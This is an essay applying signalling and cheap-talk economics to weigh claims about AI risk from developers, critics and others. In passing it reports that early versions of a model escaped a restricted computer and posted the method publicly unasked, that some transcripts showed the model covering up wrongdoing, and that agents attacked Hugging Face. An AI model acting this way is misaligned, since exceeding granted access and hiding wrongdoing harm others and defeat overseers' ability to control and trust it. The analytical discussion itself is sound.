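# Making AI risk claims credible when the claimant has a stake in the conclusion

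## When a claim from an interested party carries information

Many public claims about the dangers of AI come from a party that gains something if others believe them, such as a company that sells AI models, a group that campaigns against such companies, or sometimes an AI model answering questions about itself. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, largely because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software with little human help. The announcement appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks, in which the company also concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". Outsiders had to decide how much to believe a seller's claims about both the danger and the safety of its own product.

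Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a claim from an interested party is informative, mostly in the cases of used cars, job applicants and insurance. Their tools apply to both warnings and reassurances about AI.

### A claimant, an audience and a stake

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) lays out the basic game. A claimant (the "sender" in the theory) knows more than anyone else about the state of the world, here the size of the risk from some AI system, and sends a message about it. An audience (the "receiver") starts with a prior, the probability it gave to each possible state before hearing the message. It updates the prior based on the message and then takes an action that matters to both sides. For example, a regulator licenses the model or blocks it, or a customer decides whether to buy. The claimant's stake is whatever it gains or loses from the audience's belief, regardless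 of whether the belief is true. The formal models call this stake "bias".

A stake in the conclusion does not always make a claim less credible. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. If Sally would be happy in the job that suits her and miserable in the other, she has no reason to mislead Rayco, so she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her.

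Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that it is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, while the undemanding job is worth 1 to her if her ability is low and 0 if it is high. A low-ability Sally gets 2 if she claims high ability and Rayco believes her, but only 1 if she admits the truth, so she claims high ability, as a high-ability Sally would. Rayco therefore learns nothing from the claim and relies on its prior, which, given the payoffs in the example, leads it to offer everyone the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally gets 0 even though her claim is true. A developer with a safe model is in the same position if every developer would call its model safe, whether or not it was.

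Many real cases fall between these two. Sally may want Rayco to think her a bit abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a claimant in that position can still convey information, but only in coarse categories. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) notes that the more biased the expert is, the noisier the information. An AI developer is plausibly in the same position. It would like customers to think its model somewhat safer than it is, but it does not want to convince itself to make a release that ruins the company.

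### How far a claim should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how much a claim is worth as evidence. It is the probability that the claimant would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the claimant would make it if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence,

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio.

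Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a developer warns of danger for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. It issues 18 true warnings and 24 false ones. A warning is three times as likely when the model is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 3), so a listener who hears one should raise the probability of danger from 20% to 18 in 42, about 43%. If the developer has a strong reason to sound alarmed and warns 90% of the time in both cases, it issues 18 true warnings and 72 false ones. The probability of danger after a warning is then 18 in 90, or 20%, the same as before the warning.

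A claimant's stake makes a claim less informative, though not false, because the listener would probably have heard it even if it were untrue. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, MacCoun (1998) notes with surprise that, in surveys, most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a developer would say "safe" of 95% of its safe models and 70% of its dangerous ones, hearing "safe" raises a listener's belief in safety from 80% to only about 84%. A stake can also make a claim stronger evidence when the claim runs against it. If warnings reduce a developer's sales, so that it warns about only 30% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, a warning is 30 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and it raises the listener's belief in danger from 20%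 to 88%. Which of these developers Anthropic most resembled in April 2026 depends on what it stood to gain from alarm, and people disagree about that.

A shift in the audience's belief matters most when it changes what they do. MacCoun's threshold is to act when the probability of danger exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. A regulator who thinks that letting a dangerous model through is twice as bad as blocking a safe one should block above 33%, so the move from 20% to 43% changes the decision. A regulator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad has a threshold of 10% and would have blocked the model without the warning.

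The audience has to estimate these percentages by guessing how the claimant would have behaved if the claim were false, and people guess in favor of their own views. MacCoun describes a 1979 experiment in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between readers, and each camp rated the study that agreed with it as the better one, regardless of method. Two people who start from different priors can reasonably end up with different beliefs after the same warning, but their different priors don't justify skewing the likelihood ratio as well.

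### Lying, selective reporting and sincere bias

A claimant with a stake can mislead in three ways. It may lie, for example by reporting that its tests found no evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon when they did. It may report selectively, for example by running ten tests and publishing accurate results from only the seven that came out well. Or it may engage in motivated assessment, where it believes what it says because its stake has biased its interpretation of ambiguous results.

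MacCoun similarly distinguishes between fraud, advocacy and what psychologists call "hot" bias among researchers. In hot bias, a person wants a certain answer and drifts toward it unintentionally. The borders between these categories are not sharp, but advocacy in his sense means one-sided emphasis without outright concealment, so keeping three test results in a locked drawer would count as fraud.

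A legal penalty for false statements can deter lying, but it does little about selective reporting of true results. To detect that, the audience needs a list of every test the developer ran, preferably one written before the results were known. Neither measure does much about people who sincerely believe their own biased claims. Correcting their bias requires something other than their good faith, such as a decision rule they fixed in advance or a second judge who does not share their stake.

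There is decent experimental evidence that sincere bias exists. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors that they were working for the firm whose accounts they were judging, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the firm's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The cases were hypothetical and nobody earned anything by approving. The auditors also had reason to be strict because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

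In a second experiment, the same researchers had 112 people play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Each agent wrote a public report and a private valuation that only the experimenter saw, with a $3 bonus if the private valuation came close to that of a neutral expert panel. The private valuations were still biased, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign that the participants believed their own slanted assessments. A $3 bonus is a weak incentive to be careful, and the gap among the auditors was modest, so I would not assume the effect is the same size at a company with billions at stake.

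Proof that a claimant is sincere is therefore only limited evidence that the claim is true. Suppose leaked messages showed that a company's staff privately believe what the company says in public. That would rule out lying, but the claim would have the same likelihood ratio as the belief behind it. If the staff would come to believe "safe" of 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, even a completely honest claim that a model is safe would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

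Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos Preview before opening it to wide use by its own staff on February 24, 2026. Early versions later caused most of a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first used these versions, partly because its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers. It still judged the risk manageable in the end. Nothing in that account suggests that the February reviewers were insincere, but their tests had missed something.

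### What can make a claim believable

The theory has names for the main kinds of claim and for what happens when different claimants make them.

*Cheap talk* is a claim that takes no effort or sacrifice to make, can't be checked and doesn't bind anyone, such as a job applicant's "I'm a hard worker." It can still inform the listener, as Sally's first case shows, but only to the extent that the speaker's and listener's interests align.

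*Verifiable evidence* is evidence a claimant can withhold but not fake, such as a used car's stamped service record. A buyer may also draw conclusions from a missing record, and economists call the resulting chain of inference *unraveling*.

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals what type of claimant someone is because one type loses more by taking it than another does. Kreps and Sobel give the example of a car warranty. Suppose offering one costs the owner of a sound car $100 in expected repairs and the owner of a bad car $2,000, and buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car with a warranty. Only the owner of the sound car gains by offering one. If the repairs cost both owners the same, however much that was, buyers would learn nothing about the car from the warranty.

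Claimants *separate* when different types act differently, which lets the audience tell them apart. For example, careful drivers choose an insurance policy with a high deductible, and reckless drivers avoid it. Claimants *pool* when all types act alike, as when all landlords advertise their apartments as bright, even the dark ones.

Many claims fall between talk that carries no penalty for lying and evidence that nobody can fake, because people can lie but expect to be penalized for it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models this expected penalty as a "lying cost" and gives the example of stock analysts whose employers do business with the companies they rate, and whose recommendations tend to be inflated. In his model, the audience expects inflation and discounts every claim, so a claimant who tells the plain truth looks worse than it is.

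### Why AI risk is a hard case

Buyers, regulators and voters who hear claims about AI risk have few of the advantages of someone buying a used car. The car buyer can take the car to a mechanic, will know within a year or so whether it is bad, and is usually the only person the seller is talking to.

Much of the evidence is private. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, only the company, selected partners and outside testers (some of them government organizations) had access to the model. Important evidence about its misbehavior came from staff use and from readings of its internal activity. Other outsiders could study Anthropic's account of that evidence but could not repeat the tests.

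The outcomes that matter are also rare, and some could happen only once. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It found no clear cases from the final version of the model. A tester would need about three million independent transcripts with no cases, and a detector that misses nothing, to establish with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million. Even then, as Anthropic notes, the rate could be higher in other settings.

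Forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to check against outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%. A year without a disaster is almost equally likely under both estimates, so it barely favors the lower one. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about seventy such years to double the odds in favor of the lower estimate.

Finally, a developer's public statement reaches customers, investors, regulators and rivals at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make a claim more or less credible. In their example, a firm wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor, so neither would believe what the firm told them in private. But if telling the truth rather than lying gains the firm 3 with the raters and loses it 1 with the union in a good year,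 and loses it 1 with the raters and gains it 3 with the union in a bad year, the firm does better by being honest in public in both years. With different numbers, the temptation to mislead one audience can outweigh the firm's reason to be honest with the other, so that a claim that would have been credible in private is not credible in public.

AI companies often speak to such mixed audiences. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as intended, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by leading them up harder climbs. A customer can still quote only the first claim, and a legislator only the second. Anthropic's product page for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, puts benchmark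 scores above a warning that making such capable models generally available "comes with risks".

If a company's warning that its AI is dangerous puts off buyers as well as alarming regulators, the prospect of lost sales helps discourage false warnings. But if buyers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and pay more, the company has another reason to issue the warning, whether or not it is true.

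## What labs and critics gain from being believed

In the fall of 2026, commentators accused the heads of the largest AI companies of exploiting people's tendency to hear "dangerous" as "powerful". The companies' defenders answered that the accusers had interests too. AI companies have reasons both to alarm people and to reassure them.

### Why a company would play risk down

In most of its everyday business, an AI company benefits when people aren't worried about its product. People harmed by the product may sue, and they can use whatever the company admits about it to support their case. Paris Marx (2026) reports in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* that OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, including one by the province of British Columbia, over a mass shooting there that its chatbot reportedly helped the killer plan.

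Regulation also costs money and delays releases. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Warnings can also scare investors. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) notes that AI stocks fell during that month's warnings, although stocks fall for many reasons.

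These pressures are strongest when the bad news concerns the company's own product. A seller risks far less by saying that AI in general may become dangerous than by saying that the model on sale last month did some particular damage. The alleged reasons to exaggerate mostly apply to the general claim.

### The September warnings

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

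That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part while trying to complete a test, according to ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, responded favorably.

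Anticipating one response, Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, replied in Fortune that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, he noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, and that AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle routine office work. He also noted that an open letter had raised a similar alarm in March 2023. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, likewise argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors.

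### How alarm might pay

Serazio says that the warnings work as advertising "intentional or not", so proof that Coxon and Amodei are sincere does not answer him. He would need evidence that fear sells, and his own research gives only mixed support. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the ads he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. In ads aimed at consumers, companies seem to prefer to present AI as a harmless helper. Investors may respond differently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Uuk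 works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter.

A second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose a mandatory audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for a start-up with $100 million. The large company might welcome the audit, and public fear of AI would help it get one. Critics with different politics make this charge. Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, objects to letting the people who build AI decide how it is governed. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for making the industry more consolidated and less transparent.

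In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. Anthropic already does the kind of testing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone, and Karpf thinks it was winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown that binds every company leaves the leader in front. Amodei himself writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

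OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well, because a large company seeking capture should want mandatory audits. The lobbying is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public warnings about AI. In any case, the capture charge is a better reason to distrust a company's choice of remedy than its description of the danger. Many rules could address the same danger, including stricter liability for harm, and a company has an obvious reason to pick the one that suits it.

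The third charge is distraction. Lennard finds the timing of the warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed in August, could also explain the timing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who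 had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

Reading five headlines is limited exposure, and the participants were not legislators with many issues to handle. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result leaves open whether extinction warnings draw funding and regulators' attention away from other problems. The warnings could be true even if they have that effect.

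A company that persuades people that AI is dangerous may also gain their permission to build it quickly. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. To accept this argument, people must believe both that the danger is real and that the company is more careful than its rivals, and the second claim is more self-serving.

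### Alexander's reply

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is the most direct defense. Its author, Scott Alexander, is a blogger who has long written about AI risk as a member of the safety community. Alexander calls the charges of hype, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

Alexander first argues that experts with no tie to a big AI company are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began warning the public full-time in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion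 AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and kept warning, some of whom, like Coxon, probably gave up millions of dollars in equity.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that its 2023 survey went to about 20,000 authors from leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Their median estimate of the risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the median was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. The response rate was only 15%, and worried people might have been more likely to answer, so the invitation didn't mention risk to limit this bias. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

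This is good evidence that a person doesn't need a stake in an AI company to take the risk seriously. It is weaker evidence that people without a stake are "just as concerned". Hubinger put the chance of all humans dying within a decade at more than 10%, whereas the survey's question also counted a permanent loss of power, and one version allowed a hundred years. Amodei's fear about the next 6 to 12 months rests on events in the summer of 2026, so a survey from 2023 or 2024 can't confirm it.

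Outsiders also disagree about what to worry about. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns from 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. Of the analysts ABC7 interviewed in September, Peter Slattery of MIT gave some credence to a runaway AI, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon said he had yet to see a compelling account of how it could happen. Respondents to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) disagreed as widely. One thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible, and another wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI.

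Agreement among outsiders also counts for less if they learned their views from one another. If one warning raises a listener's probability from 20% to 43%, as in the earlier example, a second, independent warning of the same strength raises it to 69%. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, it stays at 43%.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubts that the warnings are independent. He says that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall similarly finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists among both AI developers and the people warning about AI. Karpf's description of the movement as "essentially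 a cult" isn't evidence, but the overlap is a fair reason to treat its members' warnings as less independent than they appear.

The overlap doesn't explain the survey results well. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But the people least exposed to the safety community had also thought least about the question, so their 5% estimate may be little more than a cautious guess. Hinton and Bengio are more useful witnesses because they understand the technology and became public campaigners late in their careers.

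Alexander's second argument is that the company leaders said the same things before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organizations to cooperate. Page Hedley, a policy adviser he hired that year, suggested a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

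A motive that Amodei acquired in 2021 or 2026 can't explain what he said in 2013. The 2017 record also shows that he favored cooperation among labs before he had a lead of his own to protect. It does not cover the details of his 2026 plan, where Karpf sees the benefit to Anthropic.

Early statements don't rule out selection, however. Someone who expected AI to become very powerful had a reason both to fear it and to build it, so the industry may have filled with worried people whether or not they were right. Some of this selection was deliberate. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, writes that until about 2023 the safety community thought a global pause unlikely, so it prepared for a race in which it would help if the leading companies took the danger seriously and had good safety teams. If people joined or founded these companies because they were already worried, a listener learns little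 from their leaders' worry.

Readers learn more from a claimant's change of mind than from a belief the claimant has always held. Amodei writes that calls for a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had, and that the events of 2026 changed his view. But his stake had also changed by then, because Anthropic had moved to the front of the field and was preparing to sell shares.

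Alexander's third argument is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". The aftermath of the warnings gives him some support, since it was bad for any company that had planned them to raise its share price. AI stocks fell, many lawmakers called for regulation, and Karpf told readers to treat the warnings as one more argument for halting data centers.

But a plan that is bad for the industry can still benefit the leading company, and Serazio's argument doesn't require a plan at all. Alexander offers strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out that sincere people drifted, as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment did, toward the version of the danger and the remedy that suited their employer.

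### What the other speakers have at stake

Some backers of the campaign against safety advocates have money at risk. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts using each line of attack spiked right after Coxon resigned. The most active accounts included some tied to the White House, to the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political advocacy.

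Johnston sides with the safety advocates, and his data are better evidence of shared interests than of coordination. A post that reached 173 million views would set off a spike even among critics who had never spoken to each other, and some of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties. Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups work to spread the message about AI risk, and that they deserve skepticism too.

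A nonprofit that works to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its donors stopped expecting one. AI Impacts answers the suspicion that its survey is slanted to please funders by saying that money for such work has been easy to find. That is only partly reassuring, because the money may be easy to find because funders are worried. The survey has also asked almost identical questions every year, which is a better protection against slanting. People who resign in protest can also find good jobs afterward. Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

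Companies stand to gain from bad news about their rivals. Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, as saying that when many people from those two companies call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have reason to play down future dangers, because a rule against releasing dangerous models would threaten their whole approach. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which is known for open-weight models, called for full attention to current problems and doubted the more speculative predictions.

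Officials have goals that a slowdown would frustrate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. That is a claim about strategy, and it could be true even if AI is dangerous.

Academics and writers who stress AI's present harms mostly stand to gain attention, and when they call future risks a distraction, they are complaining about who gets it. Some also sell subscriptions. Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real, and asked readers to pay for access to both, so it stood to gain from the dispute whoever was right.

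Karpf's view that Amodei means what he says deserves extra weight because it runs against Karpf's interest as a critic. Karpf could have attacked Amodei more simply by calling him a fraud. But an admission can also earn its author a reputation for candor, so the claims in the last column below are stronger evidence, though not proof.

| Claimant | Direction of stake | Claims that run against its interest |
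|---|---|---|
| Company selling a leading AI model | Calm about its own product; alarm about AI in general, if that advertises power or brings rules that protect its lead | Its own model did specific damage; it should face stricter liability or slow down alone |
| Current employees of that company | Much the same, through pay and shares | Their employer is not on track to control superintelligence |
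| Former employees who warn | Alarm, which brings attention and jobs in AI safety | Their old employer's safeguards were sound |
| Safety nonprofits and their funders | Alarm about catastrophe | The danger is smaller or further off than they had said |
| Critics who stress present harms | Alarm about present harms, calm about extinction | Company leaders are sincere; extinction stories do not reduce concern about present harms |
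| Rival AI company | Alarm about competitors' models, calm about its own | A competitor's model is safer than its own |
| Open-weight developers, and investors who oppose regulation | Calm | Some models are too dangerous to release |
| Officials who want to stay ahead of China | Calm, or the view that slowing down is impossible | Their own country should slow down |
| University AI researchers | Weak and mixed: alarm makes the field look important but invites limits on it | Research like their own needs limits |

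## Unsupported claims and how a stake coarsens them

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Listeners could not check the number, and stating it committed Hubinger to nothing. Sobel and Crawford showed that listeners who suspect a stake behind such a claim cannot recover the truth by discounting it, but can still learn from it if the stake is small enough.

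### Why exact numbers fail and ranges survive

In the simplest version of their model, the risk lies between 0 and 1, and the audience thinks every point equally likely. The claimant knows the exact risk. The audience hears the claim and then acts as if the risk had some value, which it wants to match the truth. The claimant wants the audience to act as if the risk were higher than it is by a fixed amount b, its stake. Each side loses the square of its distance from what it wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. If the true risk is t and the audience acts as if it were a,

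audience's loss = (a − t)²

claimant's loss = (a − t − b)²

Suppose the stake is 0.05 and the true risk is 0.30, so the claimant wants the audience to act on 0.35. The claimant reports 0.35 if the audience takes numbers at face value, and 0.40 if the audience learns to subtract 0.05. Whatever rule the audience uses to infer an exact risk from a report, the claimant picks the report that yields 0.35.

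The claimant can be honest when the choices are coarser, because the smallest possible exaggeration is then too large to benefit them. If the audience will act only on 0.30 or on 0.73, a claimant who wants 0.35 does best with 0.30. The audience's responses must be at least 2b apart. If they were closer, a claimant whose true risk equaled the lower response would prefer the higher one. Only claimants with risks below the lower response would then choose it, so the audience would have to lower it further. A scale of length 1 has room for only a limited number of responses at this spacing, so the claimant can report only which of a few ranges the risk falls in.

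To find the widths of the ranges, take a claimant whose true risk sits exactly on the border between two of them. This claimant must be indifferent between the two claims, or others just beside it would switch. The audience responds to each claim with the midpoint of its range. If the lower range has width w and the upper has width v, the two responses lie w/2 below the border and v/2 above it, while the claimant wants a response b above it. The claimant is indifferent when

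w/2 + b = v/2 − b, so v = w + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, the most informative conversation has the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

With a stake of 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so there are three ranges. The lowest has width (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the next two have widths of 0.333 and 0.533. If the claimant instead wants the risk to look lower by 0.05, the order of the widths reverses, and the highest range is the narrowest.

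| Claim | Meaning if the claimant wants alarm | Audience acts on | Meaning if the claimant wants calm | Audience acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.30 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.93 |

A claim is less precise when it favors the claimant's stake than when it goes against it. If someone who wants calm says "low risk," the risk could be anywhere in a range that covers more than half the scale, but if someone who wants alarm says it, the risk is in the bottom 13%.

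Stock analysts whose banks wanted business from the companies they rated produced much the same pattern in the 1990s. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that "buy" ratings outnumbered "sell" ratings by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by its end. By then, investors could learn much more from a "sell" than from a "buy", which could mean almost anything. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "buy" or "strong buy".

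The ranges get coarse quickly as the stake grows. A stake of 0.01 allows seven ranges, but the widest still covers about a quarter of the scale. A stake of 0.1 allows two, and a stake of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the audience learns nothing from the claim. With a stake that large, a claimant who wants alarm wants the audience to act on at least 0.25 even when the true risk is 0. An audience that has learned nothing acts on 0.5, which suits this claimant at least as well as 0, so the claimant has no reason to admit that the risk is 0.

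The original proof that these equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the result. (An equilibrium is a pattern of claims and responses that neither side would gain by abandoning.)

Even an audience that understands the code can end up with a poor estimate when the true risk is near the edge of a range. If the true risk is 0.48, a claimant who wants alarm says "high" and the audience acts as if the risk were 0.73, when "medium" would have brought it closer to the truth. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of these models and experiments, describe such a claimant as intentionally vague. They add that it is hard to acquit the claimant of lying if the words are also literally false, as when claimants say the risk is 1 whenever it falls in the top range.

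### Reading the phrases in AI risk reports

Nobody has measured an AI company's stake on this scale, so applying the model to actual phrases is a matter of interpretation. Suppose a developer that wants to keep people calm describes a risk as "very low but not negligible". "Very low" serves the developer's stake, so a listener should allow that it could cover a wide range of risks. "Not negligible" is probably more informative because it goes against that stake. But if the developer would use the same phrase for any AI model it had decided to release, listeners learn little from it beyond the fact that it decided to release this one.

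Round extinction probabilities may work the same way. "More than 10%" from someone who gains from alarm may be a label for "high" rather than a measurement. If so, listeners should not make much of the difference between one such speaker's 10% and another's 25%. They would learn more from hearing the same speaker say 0.1%.

Round numbers alone are weak evidence of a stake, because people also give them when they don't know the answer. The median answers in AI Impacts' survey were round, even though a single respondent among thousands had little to gain by skewing an answer. The exact cut-offs above also assume that the audience thinks every level of risk is equally likely, which few people believe about extinction. Sobel and Crawford's general result, that a claimant with a stake can credibly communicate only a range, does not depend on that assumption.

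### When nobody listens

However small the stake, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the claimant's words are unrelated to the risk and the audience ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, because a claimant who is ignored has no reason to choose words carefully, and an audience has no reason to heed words chosen carelessly. People who answer every warning from an AI company with "they would say that" may therefore help make those warnings uninformative.

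Sobel and Crawford thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, since in this version of the model both sides prefer it before they know the risk. Alexander Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) give a further reason, from later work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. It seems natural that a claimant who wants alarm but faces no risk could say so and be believed, because the admission goes against its stake. With a stake of 0.05, this claimant would much rather have the audience act on 0 than on the babbling response of 0.5, so babbling should break down.

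### People tell more truth than the model predicts

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the model on pairs of volunteers, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. One member of each pair, the sender, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the other a message about it. The other then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the secret number. The sender earned most if the choice exceeded the secret number by a set amount, the stake, which both players knew. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

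Theory predicts complete honesty with a stake of 0.5, because the next number up is 2 away and would overshoot. With a stake of 4, it predicts babbling. In the results below, a correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the two quantities, and 0 means none.

| Stake | Secret number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
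| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

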